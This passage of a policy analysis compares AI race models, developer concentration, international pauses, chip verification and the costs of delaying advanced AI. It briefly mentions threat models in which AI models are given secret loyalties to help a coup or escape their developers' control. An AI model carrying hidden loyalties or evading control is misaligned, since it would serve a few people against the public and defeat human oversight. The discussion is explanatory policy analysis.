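| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 15 | 81% |

When N is 1, the formula gives 0.0025, the same as the common rule, so a single company would develop AI just as slowly and safely as under that rule. Adding a second company creates most of the danger from racing, so merging five developers into three would help much less than merging two into one. But having only one developer also poses the greatest risk from concentrated power.

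Gan's result depends on how fast he assumed companies would race. He assumed that three racing companies would spend half their compute on research, and set the strength of the contest to match. The common rule is also close to a complete halt, and companies in the model accept it because their payoffs include no income from customers along the way. A real monopolist would have more reason to keep improving its products.

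Gan also makes the important assumption that an extra company adds danger only by making all companies move faster, so at any given pace the industry's total hazard is the same however many companies there are. If each company instead adds its own hazard, companies may spend a smaller share of their compute on research as more rivals enter, but the total danger still rises with the number of companies in every case he calculated.

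He also tested a lower starting risk. If three racing companies have a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, slowing down together under a common rule reduces it to 3.8%.

Requiring more safety work is less effective than setting a common pace. If every company had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the three racing companies would raise the share they spend on research from 50% to 75% by giving customers less. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under the same safety spending and a common pace.

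One company slowing down alone also achieves little. If it adopted the common rule's pace, the other two, still free to choose, would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic that rivals would slow down in response to a convincing promise. In Gan's model, rivals may speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize is small compared with what every surviving company keeps.

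### When rivals can restrain each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their development speed at any time and react to each other. Safety improves at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible development speed. A disaster is possible only once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety, and it would permanently end both companies' profits.

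Suppose full-speed development raises a company's own profits by α = 10% a year and lowers its rival's by β = 5% a year, and the speed of safety, g, is half of full speed. If both companies slow down to the speed of safety, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β), or 2.5% a year, of profit growth. They can therefore sustain the slower pace only if racing carries a hazard of at least 2.5% a year. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − g)α, or 5% a year.

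If the hazard is below 2.5% a year, the companies race. Between 2.5% and 5%, they may both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 5%, holding back is still an equilibrium, but racing regardless of the danger is not. The boundaries depend on how the hazard grows, and these figures assume it stays constant once capability is ahead of safety.

Companies therefore restrain themselves only when they believe the danger is high compared with the profits from racing. If α and β were ten times as large, the companies would race unless the hazard exceeded 25% a year. The rest of society would want them to slow down at a much lower hazard, because other people's losses in a catastrophe would far exceed two companies' profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies that cared about those losses would find it easier to cooperate.

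Hidden progress makes cooperation harder in the middle region. A company can develop faster in secret and build up a lead before its rival finds out and starts racing too. With the same numbers, a discount rate of 8% and a hazard of 3% a year, cooperation survives only if internal progress becomes public within about four years. With a hazard of 2.6%, the limit is about nine months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

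This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that more information usually makes the race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose a level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them another reason to cut corners. When companies can respond to each other over time, they can also use information to catch anyone who breaks an agreement. Real companies make many decisions over several years, so the model with repeated decisions fits them better in this respect.

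Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety improves at the same speed whatever the companies do. If the companies had to do the safety research themselves, a company that expected its rival to do none would gain less from waiting. The model also has only two companies, so it can't show how the number of developers affects cooperation.

There is some experimental evidence that people respond to rivals this way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a game where the unsafe choice paid more and moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one. The unsafe choice also raised that player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent did, and when they were behind.

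The pre-registered predictions failed. Unsafe choices were about as common with a maximum risk of 60% as with 90%, and participants' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. The findings about rivals come from later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, so they need repeating. Participants also played only in pairs, and a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment is some evidence that competition makes people take risks, but it didn't test whether five developers would race harder than two.

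### Publishing every finding

Gan identifies a way to stop the race without reducing the number of companies. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead. Any research a company did would advance the whole industry and raise the hazard for everyone, so each company would bear the full effect of its own decisions. In the model, companies would then slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

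He accepts that openness in practice would fall short of this. A company that published a finding six months late would have a six-month lead, so some of the contest would return. Companies could also keep part of their research secret, and foreign rivals could use the published findings without publishing their own.

Openness could also let criminals or terrorists use published methods. Gan's model leaves out this risk because its hazard represents AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Where one failure is enough to cause the harm, giving everyone the same methods could increase the danger even as the leading companies slowed down. Companies could publish safety research without most of this risk, but that wouldn't end the race to make models more capable.

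Open publication might also change the number of developers. It lowers the cost of entering the market, so more companies could build models close to the frontier. This wouldn't matter in Gan's ideal case, because nobody could gain a lead, but with partial openness more companies could compete for whatever advantage remained.

### The case against a single developer

All these models measure the danger from competition and leave out what a company could do with the power it gained by winning. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how that power could be used to seize a country. People attempting this have usually needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse to help. AI systems could replace many of them and be loyal to a single leader. A few people inside a company could also give its models secret loyalties, or keep to themselves AI abilities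 that would be useful for a coup.

More developers would help most with the last of these dangers, because rivals with similar abilities could help a government detect or resist a coup. They would help less with secret loyalties, because a country with five AI suppliers is still in danger if its army uses only one.

The Intelligence Curse, an online essay series, warns of a slower-acting danger. Governments and companies now need people's work, which gives them a reason to educate people and treat them reasonably well. If AI did nearly all the work, those in control of the AI would have less reason to care about everyone else. Democratic institutions could resist this for a while, but they would be weaker if ordinary people had no economic power.

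The essays therefore oppose national or global projects that would put advanced AI under one authority, even for the sake of safety. They compare such projects with Soviet communism, in which a supposedly temporary concentration of power gave Stalin the means to rule by terror. The campaign group PauseAI favours strict global control, but the essays quote it as accepting that centralised AI could become "a single point of failure".

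The Intelligence Curse instead proposes spreading AI widely while making society harder to attack. Companies that sell synthetic DNA would screen their orders, cities would test wastewater for new pathogens, and programmers would use AI to rewrite insecure software. These measures would be useful however many developers there were. But they would take years to put in place, and they would do more to protect against misuse than to stop a highly capable AI system from escaping its developer's control.

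A single developer would also face less scrutiny. Anthropic, for example, used data from its own models to criticise OpenAI's perplexity proposal. A government with only one company to ask would have had more trouble finding the proposal's weaknesses. Employees worried about safety could be unable to move to a more careful rival, which may make them less willing to speak up.

Another danger of having one developer is that its mistakes may go uncorrected, but adding rivals is a poor way to reduce that danger. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of missing a fatal fault in its next model. If a second company, equally good at finding faults, also had to approve the model, and its mistakes were independent of the first company's, the chance that both would miss the fault would be 1%. But if three such companies each release their own model without outside approval, the chance that at least one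 misses a fatal fault is 27%. A rival makes a model safer only if it can inspect the model and prevent its release. An independent evaluator with that power could provide the same protection without building another model.

### How the two dangers compare

Gan's figures allow a rough comparison between a single developer and three racing companies. It assumes that the single developer would have the same 5.8% chance of an AI catastrophe as companies under the common rule, that it might permanently seize power while the racing companies could not, and that such a seizure would be as bad as a catastrophe. The single developer would then be safer overall unless its chance of seizing power were above about 73%. If the race carried only a 25% risk, Gan's lower starting figure, the threshold would fall to about 22%.

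Nobody has a reliable estimate of either number. People who think AI is hard to control and trust governments to restrain a large company will probably prefer few developers, while those who think AI is fairly easy to control but doubt that any institution could restrain its owner will prefer many. The comparison also leaves out the possibility that the winner of a race might try to seize power, which is a reason to worry about racing even if power is the main concern.

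A common rule for several companies avoids most of this dilemma. In Gan's model, it protects against an AI catastrophe as well as having a single developer does, and several companies continue to exist. They would still need to agree on the rule and enforce it.

### Who develops AI now

The market for AI models has become less concentrated. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The OECD also found that the number of companies offering the best performance available at a given price rose from two to eight over three years. A company usually stays in this group for only a few months before others overtake it.

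These eight companies are not necessarily the closest to building dangerous AI, because a cheap model can offer the best value in its price range while being much weaker than the most capable one. Still, the rapid changes in the lead are consistent with a close race and suggest that no company could yet rely on keeping an ability to itself for long.

The supply of chips and computing is much more concentrated. Nvidia had about 90% of the market for graphics processing units, the main kind of AI chip, in 2023, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. Investment and leading models are also concentrated in the United States and China. The OECD worries that suppliers of chips and computing could favour their own AI products or their partners'. Governments could therefore face both many competing developers and a few suppliers with power over all of them.

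Concentration among chip and cloud companies makes limits on training easier to enforce, because a regulator has fewer companies to watch. But whoever controls those companies can also decide which developers survive, so using concentration to enforce safety rules requires some protection against that power.

### Which proposals limit concentration

Some proposals to change the structure of the AI industry would make it more concentrated, and others less. Only the first proposal in this table is strictly a concentration cap, because it sets a maximum share.

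| Proposal | Effect on concentration |
|---|---|
| Maximum share of AI compute or sales for each company | Limits it |
| The same maximum amount of compute for every company | Holds back the largest companies but sets no maximum share |
| Blocking mergers and exclusive partnerships | Keeps it from rising in those ways |
| Breaking up a leading developer | Reduces it |
| A new public developer | Usually reduces it |
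| Merging companies' work into one joint project | Increases it |
| Licences for only a few developers | Increases it |
| Antitrust exemptions for safety agreements | No direct effect |

A maximum share of 20% would require at least five developers. In Gan's model, moving from three racing companies to five raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%. The increase is much larger when a single company gains its first rival. Setting a common pace for the successor companies would therefore be much more urgent after breaking up a monopoly than after breaking up one of five companies.

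Breaking up a developer has a further problem because AI models are easy to copy. If a government split a developer in two, both halves might keep its best model and employ people who had learned the same methods. The two companies would then race each other while sharing the same weaknesses. Giving one half the models and the other the data centres would avoid that, but only one of them could then develop AI straight away.

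Merger control is milder, since companies can still grow by attracting customers. The OECD recommends examining partnerships as well as acquisitions, because a cloud company can gain influence over a developer without buying it. It warns that acting too early may discourage innovation, while acting too late may leave powerful companies in place permanently. Its recommendations are meant to preserve competition, so they don't address the possibility that stronger competition makes companies less careful.

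A joint project would merge teams, as Armstrong and colleagues advise. It would end the race among its members and let them share safety research, but it would also create the single authority that The Intelligence Curse warns about. If several governments or companies had to agree before the project could train or use a model, they would share that authority. More vetoes would make abuse harder but could delay an urgent safety fix.

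UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a government project that puts safety before speed can encourage private companies to be more careful. This depends on the project staying cautious. If its political sponsors began to worry about losing, it would become another competitor in the race.

### Agreements between competitors

A common pace would require competitors to cooperate, which antitrust law often restricts. An agreement to delay new models can protect people from danger while also shielding established companies from competition. Some critics of pacing suspect that it would mainly benefit the leading companies.

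American law leaves some room for such agreements. Gan notes that under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. He thinks the law should distinguish limits on research speed from agreements about prices or sales, though he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. One safeguard would be to have a public agency set the pace and companies supply only the evidence, which would give the companies less opportunity to use safety as an excuse to exclude newcomers.

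The White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, maintain an internal team to check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

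In Gan's model, the accord wouldn't slow the race, because a company would gain as much from speed as before. Its audits could still reduce the danger by making safety research more productive, but companies might respond by developing faster. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if companies kept to their original pace, but only to 66% in the model, where they speed up. This assumes that companies understand how much safer they have become. Audits could also reveal unexpected problems and make companies more cautious, which the model doesn't include.

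Making the accord legally binding would not limit speed either, unless lawmakers added a rule on speed. Enforcing that rule would require inspecting companies' internal work. If every company slowed down equally, none would fall behind in the race, but any company that secretly sped up would still improve its chance of winning.

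## What happens when rivals are not bound

A country can limit only the developers it governs. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Risky work may also move to places without limits, and chips that build up during a pause can speed up progress once it ends. In some cases, a limit makes one country's AI safer but the world less safe.

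### When risky work moves abroad

Economists call it leakage when an activity moves out of a rule's reach instead of stopping. Suppose a country's limit ends 100 units of risky AI training, but companies abroad take on 40 of them. If those companies are just as careful, the limit still removes 60% of the danger. If each unit is two and a half times as dangerous abroad, the limit removes none. The limit lowers total danger only if the share that moves, multiplied by the relative danger of the work abroad, is less than one.

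American limits on chip exports to China did not stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department responded with new rules. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, companies headquartered outside the United States now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Chinese companies could next rent chips in countries not on that list.

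Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, has an essay on "capability restraint", his term for deliberately slowing or steering AI development. He is fairly optimistic about limits within one country, because governments already ban some kinds of research and a serious effort to enforce a ban usually deters most people. His best reply to the worry that development will move to other countries is that frontier training depends on chips from a very narrow supply chain. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using machines from ASML. Governments with influence over such companies can hold back developers in countries that never accepted a limit.

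This control weakens as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a rogue project with 10% of a paused leader's compute could match the leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, though AI could speed up the research.

### Chips that build up during a pause

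An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as chips, that developers can turn into rapid progress when a limit ends. If compute keeps doubling every six months, as in Gan's scenario, developers would have 64 times as much after a three-year pause. They would then finish the 18-month climb in about three and a half months, leaving people very little time to respond to a dangerous model.

The overhang is this large only if companies keep buying chips during the pause. They might, because they could still sell access to existing models. If the pause made chips less profitable and factories produced fewer of them, later progress would be slower.

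*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries and finds that a joint pause greatly reduces the danger, even with the overhang. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. If both pause for a year and continue their safety research, it falls to 27%, and a two-year pause reduces it to 7%. The countries restart with more chips, but they also know much more about safety.

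That result assumes the danger ends when the first country completes its climb, perhaps because that country can then defend everyone. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower finishes too, the chance of catastrophe after a two-year joint pause is 79%. The follower does less effective safety research in this scenario, and it still must pass through the most dangerous stage.

A gradual restart would also reduce the overhang. Carlsmith would keep restraints in place at each new level of capability instead of relying on a single pause followed by a renewed race. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has a more drastic idea, described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If an agreement collapsed, each side could destroy the chips that the other had installed under it. It might use remote kill switches, or attack new data centres that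 the other side had built in a third country, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. But a kill switch would be a tempting target for hackers, and a government might use it in an unrelated dispute.

### How long a leader can wait

A careful leader may hesitate to pause if a careless rival is close behind. In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up knowledge developed by the leader. If its own research adds a units of capability a month and diffusion closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap G, its speed is a + δG. When the leader stops, the follower catches up in

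ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months

The follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. But it has less to copy as the gap narrows, so it takes 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. In a simplified version with constant research speed, it closes about 69% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculated the diffusion share from them. Nobody has measured how much a real follower copies.

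The leader can spend this time on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". If only the leader pauses for a year, the global chance of catastrophe in the scenario falls from 80% to 29%, almost as much as in a joint pause of the same length. After that year, however, the two countries are level, and the leader can't wait any longer without falling behind.

The leader can extend this time by protecting its methods better. Halving the rate of diffusion increases the catch-up time to almost 15 months, and if the leader uses all of it to pause, the chance of catastrophe falls to 18%. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip restrictions might, gives the leader about 13 months and reduces the chance to 24%. Gan does not include the cost of either measure. Better secrecy also conflicts with the idea of publishing every finding to stop companies racing.

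Losing the lead makes the world less safe only if the new leader is more careless or would use its power worse. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. Carlsmith worries that restraint could let an authoritarian country gain lasting military and economic dominance. He thinks advocates of restraint have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

### Why a domestic limit can raise the global risk

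Gan tested several limits that the leading country could adopt while the follower raced. This table shows how much of the global chance of catastrophe comes from each country's AI. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Limit in the leading country | Global chance | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| One-year pause at the start, with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |
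| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Delay before using new models for research | 87% | 51% | 36% |

With no foreign rival, the risk ceiling would lower the leader's own chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the delay would lower it to 68%. But both slow the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous. The follower keeps advancing while the leader waits, so two countries soon have highly dangerous models instead of one. An early pause avoids this because both countries' models are still fairly weak at that point. Limiting the share of compute for capability research spreads the delay over the whole period.

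This result counts against two proposals discussed earlier, the AI Futures Project's risk ceiling and Amodei's waiting period, which resembles the delay in the last row. But it assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries. If the danger from the follower continues until it finishes too, the chance of catastrophe is 99% with no limit, 99% with the ceiling and 97% with the delay. In that case neither limit increases the risk, but neither reduces it much.

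### Whether rivals would keep an agreement

A joint pause would avoid the problem of a racing follower if each government preferred keeping the agreement to cheating. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country that rushes to build superintelligence has a 50% chance of causing human extinction, compared with 10% if neither country rushes. Suppose its government values a world that it leads at 100, a more balanced world at 60 and extinction at 0. If its rival waits, rushing is worth an average of 50 and waiting an average of 54, so the government will wait too. If it values the balanced world at only 50, waiting is worth 45 and it will rush.

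In what game theorists call a stag hunt, each government mainly needs confidence that the other will wait. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would cheat even if it trusted the other, so each needs a way to deter its rival. Carlsmith thinks people too readily assume they face a prisoner's dilemma, and that expecting the other side to cheat can itself cause a race. But a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush in either case.

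Gan assumes the harder case, in which a country gains most by advancing in secret while the other pauses. A joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1.0, and advancing in secret is worth 3.2 if the other country doesn't respond in time. If it does respond in time, both are back in a race worth 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being attractive once the chance of being discovered in time for the other country to respond reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

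### The agreement clock

At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months to discover a cheating follower and respond. But compute keeps growing, so a follower that starts cheating later can close the same capability gap faster. Inspectors then have to find cheating sooner, which costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, because that is how much better a joint pause is than a race.

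| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The monitoring cost exceeds 1.5 after month 18.9, and the countries would rather race than keep paying it. If monitoring costs half as much, they can sustain the agreement until month 31.8. By then, the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree to pause.

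Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring cost as illustrations, so these dates aren't forecasts, and modest changes to the assumptions move them a long way. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5, because cooperation becomes more valuable.

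The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. But if the follower cheated from the first day and nobody responded, the leader would still reach the highest level first, about three and a half months after the scheduled restart. Being overtaken during the pause therefore matters most if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack.

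Monitoring that deters a calculating government could also fail against a reckless one, because deterring cheating takes much less monitoring than preventing it. At the minimum level needed for deterrence, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of success. To reduce that to 5% at the start of the pause, each country would have to pay about 6.7, more than four times its gain from cooperating.

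Slowing the growth of compute would make the agreement last longer and reduce the overhang. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. If compute stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time would stop shrinking. An agreement that limited chip production as well as training could last much longer, though it would reduce the supply of chips for harmless uses.

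### What inspectors would need to see

Inspectors would have to check that declared chips were doing only what their owners claimed, and that nobody was hiding enough chips to break the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a simple way to track declared chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. Governments could start this immediately if they gave the inspectors access. Later, devices on the chips could report the chips' location remotely.

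To find undeclared chips, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors at the monitored sites would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would probably need continuous physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could do more of the checking.

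According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. It estimates that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. If these figures are right, equipment may not be the main obstacle.

Secrecy may be a larger problem. A country can show inspectors its data centres, but it can't easily prove that it has no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this among the main challenges, along with the trade-off between openness and security. An inspector who sees enough to detect cheating may also see military or commercial secrets. Gan's monitoring cost doesn't include the loss of those secrets.

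Research on better methods leaves even less physical trace, since some of it needs hardly any computation. Interviews and whistleblowers might reveal a large programme, but a small group could work in secret with a few hidden chips. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule this out would itself be frightening, so he considers a pause of a few years much more realistic than one of several decades.

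Approving new models under an international agreement would also be difficult. A national regulator can examine a company's secret methods without giving them to its competitors, but Carlsmith sees no equally neutral body between the United States and China. If a Chinese inspector read the safety evidence for an American model, American officials would expect the methods to reach China. The leading country might have to give up much of its lead to get its next model approved.

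### Limits that held and one that failed

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, addressed leakage by banning trade in those chemicals with countries outside the agreement, so manufacturers gained little by moving to a non-member. A fund helped poorer countries switch to replacements, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

Cheating was also detectable in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government then took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell.

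The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, had no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret weapons programme at many sites. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. Carlsmith compares this failure with the difficulty of detecting secret research on AI methods.

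Large data centres are more like the chemical factories because they need specialised equipment and a lot of electricity, while algorithmic research is more like the weapons programme. The ozone agreement was also easier to keep because manufacturers had replacements for most uses, whereas nothing yet offers all the military and commercial advantages of more capable AI.

Detecting cheating helps only if a government has time to respond. Gan notes that a 1989 American assessment of START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, considered response time separately from gathering information and judging whether a violation mattered. A missile agreement can remain stable for years if neither side can quickly build enough extra missiles to gain an advantage. During an AI pause, however, the time available to respond keeps shrinking as compute grows.

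### Plan A and the MIRI draft

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035 when AI is as capable as top human experts, and restart in 2040. The MIRI draft would stop development much earlier, before AI could automate AI research, by banning large training runs.

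| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the halt | Five years, from 2035 to 2040 | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades |
| Training | Only in audited data centres, with a halt from 2035 | Ban on large runs, approval for medium-sized ones |
| Research | Countries make it visible to each other | Ban on work towards superintelligence |
| If a country breaks the agreement | Others could destroy chips installed under it | Sanctions, then disruption of dangerous projects |

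Both plans rely on declared chips and inspected data centres, but Plan A also makes research visible. This could reveal cheating and let countries share safety findings, but it would also make the two countries more alike, which shortens the time an agreement can last. If the countries have equal capability and compute, Gan's agreement lasts only until month 12.4, even if a cheating country needs the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead. Plan A would need much cheaper monitoring, slower compute growth or both to sustain a five-year pause.

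The MIRI draft would require less sharing of sensitive methods and would halt development at a safer level. A secret project would have further to go to gain a decisive advantage, which would give inspectors more time. But the halt might have to last for decades while methods improved in secret. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives this as one reason for rejecting a permanent pause. It also expects such a pause to collapse within years or decades, after which the race might resume in worse conditions.

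A hidden project could be a problem for Plan A as well. Kokotajlo argues that one running on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the visible projects. That is a good argument while the visible projects are advancing, but they would be paused from 2035 to 2040. At the rate of improvement that Carlsmith uses, a hidden project with 1% of their compute could catch up in about four and a half years, just before the pause ended. Catching up would probably take longer, because a small project couldn't run many large experiments.

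### US-China talks in December 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI risks, but they have announced no limits on training, chips or research. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they held their first AI dialogue in September 2026. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced further talks, with the next planned for November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their almost identical statements.

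Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use the visit to advance the dialogue, which aims partly to share ways to test advanced models (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards, he said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

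By December, the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, says Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng apparently did not hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. The dispute over chips has also continued. China's government opposed the American rules on overseas data centres, which took effect on the day the presidents met.

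Several senior Chinese AI figures rejected a general slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs a large state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen, said "development is paramount", though he would restrict systems that could rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace. He also urged the two governments to make the incident channel work by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which ones they must report. That would give officials practice in sharing sensitive information, but it wouldn't let either side check the other's data centres.

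## What delay costs and who bears it

A limit that postpones a useful technology harms the people who would have benefited sooner. If advanced AI would cure a common cancer, a year's delay means another year of deaths from it. Opponents of limits say this harm is certain while the catastrophe is speculative. Economists and philosophers have tried to compare the two by calculating the highest chance of catastrophe that people should accept in return for the benefits. Their answers range from less than 2% to 97%, and a few assumptions account for most of the difference.

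### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes people 10% richer every year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and he values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times as much. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI for another year. If the risk were 2% a year, the loss would be 12%, and they should stop at once. Jones says he made up both risks to illustrate the trade-off.

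As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they should eventually stop using the AI even if the risk of extinction is only 1% a year. When they should stop depends on their aversion to risk, which Weitzman called η. If η is 1, they should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a 33% chance of extinction. If η is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted a 4% risk.

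Jones also considered a single choice between never adopting AI and adopting it with a one-off risk of extinction. This table gives the highest risk worth taking, assuming incomes would otherwise grow by 2% a year.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

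If risk aversion is 2 or more, money can improve a person's well-being only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives are different because Jones measures them in the same units as the danger. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people might reasonably risk a good deal for that. How much risk is acceptable therefore depends more on whether AI would extend lives than on how rich it would make people.

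If AI only made people richer, giving more weight to the future would lower the acceptable risk, because extinction would destroy more. If AI also halved the death rate, giving more weight to the future could raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. But this second result depends on AI having to be adopted now or never. If people could spend ten years making AI safer and then adopt it, later generations would get the longer lives anyway. Jones accepts that delaying might be better while the risk is still falling.

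He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, since each person faces the same danger. Many people think extinction is much worse than that, and counting it as worse would lower all the figures in the table.

### The best time to launch for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and people now alive have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then give people more expected years of life than never launching it, as long as the chance that it killed everyone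 was below 97%. If a successful superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

People would often do better to wait until superintelligence was safer. The waiting times in this table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and count later years as much as earlier ones.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
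|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In this model, about 2.5% of people die each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it saves more people from a failed launch than would die before a successful one. If safety research cuts the risk of a failed launch by 10% a year, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%. If research halves the risk each year, they should wait until it reaches about 3%. Waits are longest when research is slow but still useful.

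If people discount future years by 3% annually, distant centuries count for less relative to the danger of dying soon. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best wait then rises from zero to 29 years. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the best choice would again be to launch immediately.

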